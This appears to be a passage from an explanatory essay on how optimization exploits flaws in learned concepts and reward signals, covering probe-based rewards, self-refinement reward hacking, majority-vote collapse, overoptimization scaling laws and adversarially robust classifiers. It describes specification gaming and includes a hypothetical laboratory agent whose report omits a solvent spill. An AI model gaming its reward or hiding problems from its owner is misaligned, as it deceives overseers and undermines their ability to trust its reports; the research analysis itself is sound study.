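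The training also had safeguards besides the probe. The frozen copy of Gemma first judged each intervention in words, and the probe's score counted only if the intervention passed. An illegible intervention got −0.2, and one that was vague or talked about the correction exercise got zero, so nonsense that scored well on the probe would have earned no reward. The researchers also used an adjustable penalty on retractions to steer the mix of actions toward 60% corrections and 40% retractions. After 60 steps, correct retractions had risen from 13% to 50% of the detected errors, while successful corrections had dropped from 4% to under 3%. Retracting was the easier way to earn reward, and the penalty then pushed the model back toward corrections. Because the experiment tested the probe together with these safeguards, we can't tell from it how the probe would have done alone.

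The most serious reservation is that Gemini assigned the final grades, using the same prompts and tools it had used to label the probes' training data. If Gemini too readily accepts corrections that name a precise date, a probe trained on its labels will learn to reward precise dates, the model will learn to supply them, and Gemini will pass them in the final test. The test would therefore show whether the model exploited differences between the probe and Gemini, but it would mostly miss exploitation of Gemini's own errors. The researchers checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the web searches themselves. This makes a large hidden error less likely, but the sample is small for finding rare ones.

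Training did cause one clear harm. Between 10% and 15% of the claims the detector flags are true. When asked to reconsider these, the original model maintained about 37% of them, and the trained model maintained essentially none. The reward rule explains this without the model having to fool the probe. Maintaining a claim earned zero, whereas a legible and specific correction earned at least 0.1, however bad it was. The reward probes were also trained only on interventions on unsupported claims, so they had no examples of a true statement wrongly "corrected". This is closer to specification gaming than to exploiting a concept, and the 58% already includes a deduction for it.

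### A probe that rewards useful exercises

A related experiment has a better ground-truth measure. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the generator, to write exercises for another, the solver. They counted an exercise as useful if the solver succeeded in one, two or three of eight attempts, since a solver learns little from exercises it always or never gets right. Running the solver during training is slow, so they trained a probe to predict usefulness from the activations of a frozen model that reads the exercise. The generator's reward was the probe's raw score for valid exercises and −0.2 for invalid ones, such as code that doesn't run. After training, they measured usefulness without the probe, by running the solver on fresh exercises and counting how many were useful.

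For programming puzzles aimed at a 3-billion-parameter solver, using a probe's score as the reward raised the share of useful exercises from 10.1% to 20.0%. Using the solver's actual results as the reward raised it to only 14.0%. The researchers don't isolate the reason, but a yes-or-no label carries less information per exercise than a graded score. The probes were weak, with balanced accuracy between 0.59 and 0.66 across all the tasks (guessing scores 0.5), so even a poor probe can apparently be a good target for a while.

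The gains came with a loss of variety. About 74% of the trained generator's puzzles for this solver were about sorting, while the original generator's most common topic made up 32% of its puzzles. One published example of a useful puzzle sorts a list, computes running totals and returns the last one. Sorting doesn't change the total, so the function just adds up the list, yet the solver recovered it in only two of eight attempts. The puzzle meets the definition of useful, but it seems unlikely to teach a solver much. A generator can therefore do well on both the probe and the ground-truth measure without producing the kind of puzzles the researchers wanted.

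The software engineering results show a different problem. A 27-billion-parameter generator planted bugs in real code, and the solver had three attempts to fix each one. A bug was useful if the solver fixed it in some attempts but not all.

| Valid bugs that the solver fixed | Training code: original | Training code: trained | New code: original | New code: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 61.4% | 18.4% | 72.1% | 19.6% |
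| Sometimes | 21.8% | 26.6% | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Never | 16.8% | 54.9% | 18.0% | 60.8% |

The middle group, whose growth Wolf and colleagues emphasize, doubled on new code, but the group of bugs that the solver never fixed grew much more. The generator seems to have learned to write harder bugs, and went well past the difficulty the probe was meant to select. This is a moderate Goodhart effect. The probe's score was still somewhat related to usefulness, but most of the bugs that stopped being too easy became too hard. The numbers are small, with only 61 valid bugs from the original generator on new code, and there was only one training run.

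The researchers also removed the validity check and rewarded only the probe's probability. This ablation comes closest to testing what would have happened to Gemma without its extra judges. The version with the check and the raw score matched or beat the probe-only version on the share of useful exercises, and its variety remained competitive. This mild result suggests that the probe alone did about as well in some settings. It is hard to interpret, though, because the probe-only version also changed the scale of the reward. The check was also narrower than Gemma's judges, since it tested only whether an exercise could be run or graded, not whether it was good.

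A follow-up experiment gives the clearest case of an exploited probe. The researchers collected valid puzzles that the first probe had scored highly but that were too easy or too hard for the solver. They added puzzles from the overused family and trained a second probe to separate all of these from useful ones. When the second probe was the only probe in the reward, 99.7% of the generator's puzzles were valid but only 1.8% were useful. The generator had switched almost entirely to easy string manipulation, and the solver got 88.6% of the puzzles right on every attempt. The validity check didn't prevent this because trivial puzzles also run correctly. Rewarding the lower of the two probes' scores worked much better, with 15.3% of puzzles useful and about the original variety, though each of these variants had only one run.

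Training penalized the generator for drifting from the original model's output probabilities, and the size of this penalty also mattered. When the researchers lowered it to 0.02, a fifth of the value they eventually used, the run on mathematics problems collapsed completely.

### Asking the model for its verdict

Asking a model for its judgement is simpler than reading its activations, and Prasad and colleagues tried this as a comparison. The untrained Gemma rated its own interventions from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept the best-rated of 256. These resolved about 22% of the detected errors, against 34% when the probes chose from the same interventions. In an earlier version of the project, they had trained Gemma on its own ratings, and it hallucinated more than before. They attribute this to the ratings, which were poor at separating good interventions from bad ones. They found the training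 run too expensive to repeat under the final conditions, so its result deserves only modest weight. Still, a model's stated judgements and probes on its activations can evidently differ considerably in quality.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied what happens when a model revises its work to suit its own judgement, without any training. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote the essay. They repeated this for five rounds. Three human raters with a background in the humanities then scored each version against the same rubric, and no rater saw more than one version of the same essay.

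With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where the human and judge scores both kept rising. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or got worse toward the end. With GPT-4, the gap between judge and human scores was smaller, and the human scores recovered in the later rounds.

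The researchers suggest that the author and judge, being the same model, share the same blind spots, so the rewriting drifts toward essays that both overrate. One of their controls counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which had the rubric but hadn't seen the conversation, gave the essays scores close to the human ones. If the essays had scored well by exploiting GPT-3.5's concept of a good essay, this copy should have overrated them too. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also depended on how much history the author and judge shared. It was clear when both saw the same number of earlier rounds, and larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one, but it was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Something about judging within a shared conversation seems to inflate the scores. A judge that has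 just asked for more vivid detail may, for instance, give an essay credit for following its advice.

### Rewarding the majority answer

A model's judgement can also be implicit in how often it gives an answer. If a model solves the same mathematics problem 32 times, the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, turned this into a reward. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and every solution y received

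r(y) = 1 if answer(y) = the majority answer, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model writes 32 solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 7. Fourteen of them give 7, ten give 9, and the other eight are scattered. The training rule rewards the most common answer without using the correct one, so the fourteen solutions earn a reward and the model becomes more likely to answer 7. If fourteen solutions had given 9 and ten had given 7, the same rule would have taught the model to answer 9.

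At first this worked well. On two of the three training sets, the model did about as well on new competition problems as a model trained on the true answers. On the third, a harder collection of about 17,400 problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of the other model's final performance. With each training set, its peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's. But on DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, at almost the same moment that the reward rose sharply. The outputs had become strings of nearly random text that all ended in the same final answer, whatever the problem was. A model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum reward because its answers always agree.

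Someone who had stopped the DAPO run at step 360 would have seen only improvement, so a steady rise in the ground-truth measure evidently doesn't rule out a sudden fall soon afterwards. An experiment that ends early could miss that fall. Steps aren't comparable across the two studies, since each DAPO step used 512 solutions and each Gemma step used 32,768 interventions.

In the collapse, a model becomes fixed on one answer to each question, and it also starts giving the same answer to different questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 as training on majority answers continues, even if that answer is wrong. This alone doesn't make the model give the same answer to every question. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model directly on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, it settled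 on a separate answer for nearly every problem, and its accuracy held up. They conjecture that with so few problems, the model soon agreed with itself on all of them, so the reward no longer provided a training signal. A large training set keeps supplying new problems on which the model still disagrees with itself, and giving the same answer to all of them is an easy way to become consistent.

Several methods delayed or avoided the collapse. One was to stop training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. Training only on the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. Taking the majority answers from the original model and leaving them fixed also kept training stable, with about the same accuracy. This last method resembles using the frozen copy of Gemma, because the model in training can no longer raise its reward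 by changing the standard it has to meet.

Later work has made the early gains look less general. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. Majority rewards helped only the models that had extra mathematical training. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers did even worse (see the section on feedback).

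Rahman and colleagues also got majority rewards to work on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that had previously failed. Training it first on worked reasoning made the rewards modestly useful, and adding 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand made the gains substantially larger. Training it on final solutions without the reasoning did not help. So whether this reward works depends heavily on what the model can do before optimization begins.

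Other researchers have tried to refine the vote, for example by rewarding solutions whose intermediate steps consistently support their answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026) reports that such refinements can make training more stable, but that the safeguards against unreliable votes leave the reward tied to the model's own distribution of answers. Consensus among those answers provides no independent guarantee that they are correct.

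### What did the searching?

In all of these experiments, an optimizer outside the model searched for high-scoring outputs. Reinforcement learning does this over hundreds of updates, making outputs more likely if they scored well and less likely if they scored badly. The model doesn't have to predict its score or compare ways of raising it. After the collapse on DAPO, Qwen writes the same answer every time because training has made it the most probable output. There is no evidence that Qwen considers the correct answer and rejects it because it expects that answer to win fewer votes. In best-of-n sampling, the model doesn't see the scores.

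An exploited probe or verdict therefore doesn't show that the model's own planner would exploit the concept. Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train the laboratory agent on a probe's output, and it ends up making glass beads. If they then repair the probe so that beads score zero, the agent will keep making beads until they train it again, because it doesn't use the probe when it acts. But if the agent's planner maximized its own concept of a diamond, and the developers repaired that concept, the agent would stop making beads at its next decision.

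The essay experiment is less clear-cut. Nobody trained GPT-3.5 to please the judge, and it chose its own edits after reading the feedback, so some planning toward a higher score may have taken place inside the model. But the researchers built the feedback loop, and GPT-3.5 received the judge's verdict as text. It was responding to a stated opinion rather than planning with one of its own concepts as the target.

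Positive results give some indirect evidence about planners, because they show that outputs with undeserved high scores exist and that the model can produce them. A planner would need both to exploit the same score, but whether it would find such outputs depends on which plans it considers. After millions of attempts, reinforcement learning can find a flaw that a planner comparing a few dozen sensible plans would miss. But a planner can use knowledge that blind trial and error can't. An agent that understands optics might think of the light-scattering film immediately, while a training process would have to wait until some agent coated a bead by chance. The good result with Gemma therefore doesn't show that a planner aimed at the same concept would behave well.

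These scores are also only indirect evidence about the concepts a planner might use. Mini and colleagues edited the cheese channels and watched the maze agent change course, so they knew that its behaviour depended on those channels. Prasad and colleagues selected their probes for accuracy and calibration, which shows that Gemma's activations contain the information but not that Gemma uses it to decide what to write. A majority vote is even less direct because it counts only final answers, and a model could represent an answer as doubtful and still give it 32 times out of 32.

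## How strong must a search be to find a flaw in a concept?

Choosing among 256 interventions for each of Gemma's claims did no visible harm, while prolonged training on majority rewards ruined Qwen. We need a unit of search strength that doesn't depend on the task to compare results like these and to judge how hard a maze agent searches.

### Measuring search in nats

Suppose that without any search the laboratory agent would pick plan x with probability p(x), and that with a search it picks x with probability q(x). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the search has shifted its choices:

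KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln[q(x) / p(x)]

The divergence compares each plan's probability under the search with its probability beforehand. It is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the two, taken over the plans the search picks, and is measured in nats. A search that leaves the probabilities unchanged has a divergence of zero. If the search always picks one particular plan that had a 1 in 100 chance beforehand, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

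Best-of-n sampling has a simple formula. Give each plan a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of plans that score below it. A plan drawn at random is equally likely to have any rank, but the best of n plans has rank u with density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to about 2.5 nats for the best of 32 interventions and 4.5 for the best of 256. It grows slowly with the number of draws, reaching only 12.8 for the best of a million.

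*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers used to treat as exact, is only an upper limit. Its simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many draws a search takes, it can at most pick the better output every time, which is a shift of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, which a model hardly ever repeats word for word, but it can be far too high for an agent with few options.

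The number of plans an agent compares can also greatly understate the strength of its search. Suppose an agent proposing plans blindly would come up with the glass beads once in a million plans. An agent that understands optics might consider just three plans, always including the beads, and pick the beads. Best-of-three sampling gives 0.4 nats, but relative to blind proposals this agent has moved ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Most of the search took place when the agent learned what to propose. Similarly, *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites a version of MuZero, a game-playing program, that plays Go strongly after simulating only two or four lines of play per move. It can do this because a trained network suggests the moves.

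Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn against using nats to compare different kinds of optimizer. A change in punctuation, for example, moves a model away from its old outputs, and so adds nats, without raising its score. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more nats than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. The formula above also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, so it can't convert the nearly 12 million interventions in Gemma's training run into nats. Measuring the nats would require comparing the trained model's output probabilities with the original's.

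### A concept with ordinary errors

The harm done by a given number of nats of search depends on the concept's errors. Suppose a plan's true value V and the concept's error E are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent sees only the score C = V + E and picks the plan with the highest score. Half the variance in scores comes from the error, so this is a poor concept.

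For a plan with score c, the average true value is

c × Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(E)] = c/2

Gao and colleagues prove a slightly more general form of this identity. The highest-scoring of 100 plans has an average score of 3.5, so its true value averages about 1.8. With a million plans, the average score rises to 6.9 and the average true value to 3.4. An agent that could see V directly would get 2.5 and 4.9, so choosing by the noisy concept gets about 71% of the possible value in both cases.

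This is a harmless form of the optimizer's curse. The agent gets only half of what it predicts, and the gap grows with more search, but searching more never makes the result worse. If every concept had errors like these, retargeting a planner would waste some effort but wouldn't lead to the beads.

### Errors with a heavy tail

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Insurance losses and stock market returns often have heavy tails. Suppose the error still has mean 0 and variance 1 but now has density 2/[π(1 + x²)²], a rescaled version of the Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Numerical integration gives the following averages for the true value of the chosen plan.

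| Plans compared | Nats | True value, normal error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

With ten plans, the two concepts do equally well. With the heavy-tailed error, the true value peaks at a few dozen plans and then falls almost to zero, which is what the agent would get by picking a plan at random. By then, the average score has climbed to about 80.

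This is because a high score can come from value and error together or from error alone. With normal errors, a score of 6.9 is about 150,000 times as likely to come from an even split between the two as from error alone, because two moderately unusual numbers are more likely than one very unusual one. With heavy-tailed errors, error alone is the more likely source. For example, a score of 80 could come from a value of 0 and an error of 80, or from a value of 2 and an error of 78. An error of 78 is only about 10% more likely than an error of 80, but a value of 2 is only about a seventh as likely as a value of 0. A score of 80 therefore carries almost no information about V.

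Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. Their agent accepts any plan that scores at least t, and they ask what happens to the average V of the accepted plans as t rises. It returns to the average over all plans if four conditions hold:

- V and E are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- E is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. For a high threshold, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than the threshold is about twice the chance that a single error exceeds it.
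- The tail of V is sufficiently thinner than the tail of E. For some p > 1, the ratio t^p × P(V > t) / P(E > t) goes to zero as t grows.

The example in the table meets all four. Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse. If V has no upper limit, and the error is independent of V and has a thin enough tail, the average V of the accepted plans grows without limit.

The good result depends heavily on independence, which is the least realistic condition. Suppose V is normal with variance 1, and the concept makes no errors on plans where V is above 1 or below −1. On the mediocre plans in between, it makes normal errors with variance 4. The errors average zero at every level of V and have no heavy tails. But very high scores come almost entirely from the mediocre plans, so a strong search ends up with a plan whose true value is no higher than 1. The glass beads are closer to this example than to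 the table, since the film causes errors only on objects that aren't diamonds.

Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty, which developers often use when training language models to keep the model close to the original, where they hope its reward is accurate. With the heavy-tailed error above, about one plan in five billion has an error of more than 1,000. Suppose an agent picks one of these plans 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from its original behaviour is only 0.17 nats, less than if it always took the higher-scoring of two random plans. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some change in behaviour raises the average reward by an arbitrarily large amount with arbitrarily little KL divergence. If true value has a thin tail, such a change barely affects its average.

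### Why a weak search can't reveal the tail

The first row of the table shows why testing is hard. With ten plans, an experimenter who measured the true value of each choice would find the heavy-tailed concept slightly better than the normal one (1.13 against 1.09), because most of its errors are smaller.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the reward distributions of two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, the rewards looked roughly normally distributed. The rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret, because one outlier might indicate a heavy tail. Even if a sample of 30,000 contains no example of a flaw, the flaw could still affect about one text in 10,000.

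They therefore also searched for high-reward texts with a method developed for attacking language models. The best text scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama had almost no chance of writing it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Selecting high-reward texts from Llama's normal output would gain far more for the same number of nats. This is decent evidence against a tail heavy enough to cause catastrophe in this reward model. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't conclusive, because there are more than 10^2000 possible texts and their search covered a tiny fraction of them.

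### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure in detail how true quality changes as a language model is pushed toward a flawed reward. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

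The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, and the original model's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the curves well:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's flaws lower it. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times as many nats. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times as many nats as at the peak.

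As proxies grew larger, β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with proxy size. The language model's size had much less effect on overoptimization. The larger of two models gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same number of nats.

The best-of-n formula also correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), although the researchers had chosen it after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats).

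The averages hide a lot of variation. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. With 30 draws, the top-scoring answer was a vague sentence about stirring liquids, and with 100 it was one about tornadoes. With 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. The gold model is evidently imperfect too. Its scores are ground truth only by stipulation, so the experiment can't detect flaws that the proxy and the gold model share.

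Independent normal errors can't explain why the gold score fell, because with them it would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as very long ones. Kwa and colleagues found thin tails in the open reward models they tested, so they suspect that the errors depend on quality, as in the example with the mediocre plans. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. We can't tell from the curves alone which explanation is right, but none of them involves a model that sets out to fool its judge. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that, and warned that the trends might not hold for models that could.

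Later work has changed several details but not the general findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. The proof by Beirami and colleagues, published in final form in 2025, means the nats on the best-of-n curves are upper limits rather than exact values.

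The most substantial revision concerns the amount of data. Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, a search of K nats guided by M comparisons can raise the average true reward by at most

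σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part explains why the early curves rose with √KL. The other part limits the gain however hard one searches, because M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, and even the best of those is only so good. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), more search can't raise the limit any further.

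To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with up to 8,192 draws, or 8 nats. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. The 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only about 40%.

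These fits describe how high quality peaks but not how steeply it falls afterward. The limit itself doesn't predict a fall. The experiments also used best-of-n sampling and an idealized form of reinforcement learning, not actual training runs. For a planner with a fixed concept, extra search soon stops helping, whether or not it also does harm.

### The empty translation

In all these cases, the experimenter could only search harder and watch the trend. Machine translation offers a rare case in which researchers found the plan with the very highest score. A neural translation system gives every possible output a probability, the product of the probabilities of its words:

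P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × …

Here x is the source sentence, and the last factor is the probability of stopping. The official objective is to output the most probable translation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are more possible translations of up to 20 pieces than atoms in the observable universe, so systems use shortcuts. Greedy search takes the most likely next piece each time. Beam search keeps and extends a fixed number of the best partial translations, often ten.

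Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a search method that is guaranteed to find the translation a model considers most likely. Adding a piece to a translation can only lower its probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less likely than a complete one it has found. The method was slow, but it found the most likely translation of all 2,169 sentences in an English–German test set. The table compares the results. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, and a search error means that the method missed the most likely translation.

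| Search method | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. This happened most often with long sentences, and almost always with those above 40 word pieces. It can happen because a translation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a good translation has 30 words and the system gives each a probability of 0.6, the whole translation has a probability of about one in 4.5 million. The empty translation is then more probable if the system gives stopping immediately a one-in-a-million chance.

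The ordinary output would not have revealed this. Ten-beam search gave good translations because it usually failed to find the best-scoring one. Slightly stronger search gave only a faint sign of the problem. According to *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, BLEU peaks at a beam of 10 and then falls as translations get too short. But even a beam of 100 missed the highest-probability translation for 53.6% of the sentences in Stahlberg and Byrne's test. Beam search can also miss that translation because it never compares partial translations of different lengths.

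A larger, highly tuned system reduced the problem but didn't remove it. It reached a BLEU of 31.7 with ten-beam search, and still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences. Forbidding very short outputs didn't help much. When the researchers required translations to be at least a quarter of the source length, many of the highest-probability translations were only slightly longer than that. When they instead fixed the length to that of the ten-beam translation, exact search did no damage, and BLEU on the shorter sentences they could test was 37.0 with either exact or beam search. So the main flaw was in how the system compared translations of different lengths.

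The example also shows that divergence in nats can rank searches wrongly by strength. If a system always outputs the same translation, its divergence from random sampling is the negative logarithm of that translation's probability. In the 30-word example, this is 15.3 nats for the good translation and 13.8 for the empty one. Exact search, which returns the empty translation, therefore scores as weaker, although it is the only search sure to find the maximum. When the score is the system's own probability, the rate of search errors is a better measure of search strength.

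Here too an outside procedure did the searching, and probability isn't quite a concept of good translation. But a planning agent can likewise look well behaved because its search keeps missing the plan that its own score ranks highest. A better search algorithm could then make the agent behave worse without any change to its goals.

### When habit keeps the search on safe ground

A planner may also avoid errors because of where it looks. MuZero combines a learned model of its task with a value network and a policy network, which suggests moves. Before it acts, it simulates many sequences of moves. At each step of a simulation, it takes the move a with the highest value of

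Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the estimated value of the move, π(a) is the probability that the policy network gives it, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is a factor that changes slowly. A move that the policy network considers unlikely gets a small bonus, so the search rarely tries it unless it already looks good.

He and colleagues trained agents of this kind on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the video game Breakout. They compared the rewards the learned model predicted for sequences of moves with the rewards those sequences produced. In all three tasks, the prediction error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This makes sense, because the model had learned from the agent's own past behaviour.

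The researchers then removed the policy network's guidance, so that the search treated all moves alike. The agent could still balance the pole to some extent, but planning with the learned model failed completely in the other two tasks. The unguided search worked when the researchers gave it a perfect model of the task, so the learned model caused the failures. In pole balancing, they also confirmed directly that prediction errors were smaller in guided searches than in unguided ones.

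This gives some support to the argument, made by the defender of Turner's position, that an agent's plan generator would seldom propose fake plans because it had learned from successful ones. But models from early in training evaluated later, better behaviour poorly in two of the three tasks, so habits that keep a search away from bad forecasts can also keep it away from good new plans. In Breakout, planning with the learned model never did better than following the policy network alone.

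The study doesn't quite show exploitation. The errors were in the agent's forecasts, not in its concept of a good outcome. Because He and colleagues measured the size of each error but not its direction, we also can't tell how often the unguided search chose a plan because the model overrated it, and how often the forecasts were too poor to be useful.

### How hard do the maze and Sokoban agents search?

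We can set an upper limit on the strength of the cheese-seeking agent's search. A 13×13 maze has at most 169 squares. If the agent would otherwise be equally likely to head for any of them, a search that always found the best square would shift its choice of destination by at most ln 169, or 5.1 nats, about as much as best-of-460 sampling. That is the limit for a perfect planner, and we have no evidence that the agent compares destinations at all.

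A similar calculation for Sokoban gives no useful limit. With four possible moves at each step, fixing a sequence of 50 moves could take up to 69 nats, though many sequences lead to the same position. The network seems to use far less than that, because it extends a few paths and chooses one that connects. Comparing its move probabilities with and without extra thinking time would measure the extra thinking in nats, but not the planning it does in its first few ticks.

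The Sokoban agent's gains from extra thinking time could equally mean that it is on the rising part of a curve like Gao and colleagues' or that its curve never turns down. To find out which, researchers would have to identify the score that the network's search is raising, then raise it well beyond the point where the agent normally stops.

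## How does the quality of the concept change the outcome?

The concept in the cheese maze is very easy to get right, because the picture the agent receives shows exactly where the cheese is. In a small maze, an experimenter could move the cheese to every square and check the concept each time. If it passed every check, even a strong search would have no errors in the concept to exploit.

The concept "the user would approve" is vague, and it has to apply to situations nobody has seen. Suppose the developers of the materials laboratory retarget its agent from diamonds to whatever the owner would approve of. One plan yields 70 diamonds but spills some solvent, and the agent's report to the owner leaves out the spill. She would approve based on the report but object if she knew everything. In most of the cases the network learned from, the reports were complete, so approval based on the report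 matched approval based on all the facts, and the network could have learned either concept. If it learned the one based on the report, a strong search will favour plans like this one, because hiding a problem is often easier than avoiding it.

"Diamond" lies somewhere between these cases. Chemists agree on what counts as one, but an agent could make an unlimited variety of objects that its concept might misclassify. The best experiments on concept quality, which use image recognition, are similar. People can usually tell at a glance whether an optimized picture really shows a dog, but a colour picture of 224×224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so there are too many possible pictures for anyone to check the concept on all of them.

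### Pictures from two kinds of classifier

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained the same type of network, a ResNet-50, to recognize objects in two ways. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to make its average error on the training pictures small. Adversarial training makes the error small even after small, harmful changes to each picture:

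minimize over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, L the network's error and δ a change to the pixels no larger than ε. For each picture, a short search finds the δ that raises L as much as possible, and the network then learns to label the changed picture correctly.

For both networks, the researchers picked one activation in the layer just before the network's decision and used the same gradient search to adjust a picture so that the activation was as high as possible. With the ordinary network, the activation rose, but the picture usually looked meaningless or much like the one the search had started from. The search on the adversarially trained network produced recognizable features, which were the same whether it started from a photograph or from random noise. These features also appeared in the unaltered photographs that produced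 the highest values of that activation.

In another test, they adjusted one photograph until its activations in that layer matched those of a different photograph. The ordinary network's activations could match closely while the picture hardly changed. A close match in the adversarially trained network required changing the pixels by far more than ε, and the result looked like the second photograph. A search against this network therefore has to produce something like the real thing to get a high score, which is what we would want from a planner's concept.

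Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this property to generate pictures. They started from a blurry random image with roughly the colours and layout of the desired class, then made 60 small changes that raised the class score. The pictures could change by up to 40 in the units used for ε, although the network had been trained to resist changes of only up to 3. The results were recognizable animals and objects. The network correctly classified only 45% of ordinary photographs, considerably fewer than a standard ResNet-50, so accuracy on typical inputs is a poor guide to how well a concept holds up under this sort of search.

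The Inception Score overstated the quality of the pictures. It depends on how confidently another network recognizes them, and on it they beat BigGAN, then a leading image generator, by 259.0 to 233.1. They did much worse on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, inputs optimized to fool a network, and that such inputs often fool other networks too. The Inception Score was therefore a bad ground-truth measure, because it shared some of the flaws that the search could exploit.

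Adversarial training also leaves some visible errors. In one experiment, researchers trained a network this way to distinguish horses from zebras, then adjusted pictures of zebras to raise the "horse" score. The pictures did not turn into plausible horses, and the network seemed to associate horses with blue sky. The training had protected the network only against small pixel changes, and adding a blue sky is a large change.

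Developers who wanted to train the concept "the user would approve" in this way would first have to say which changes to a plan should make no difference. This is easy for pictures, because people don't notice small changes to the pixels, but a small change to a plan, such as leaving one line out of a report, can matter a lot.

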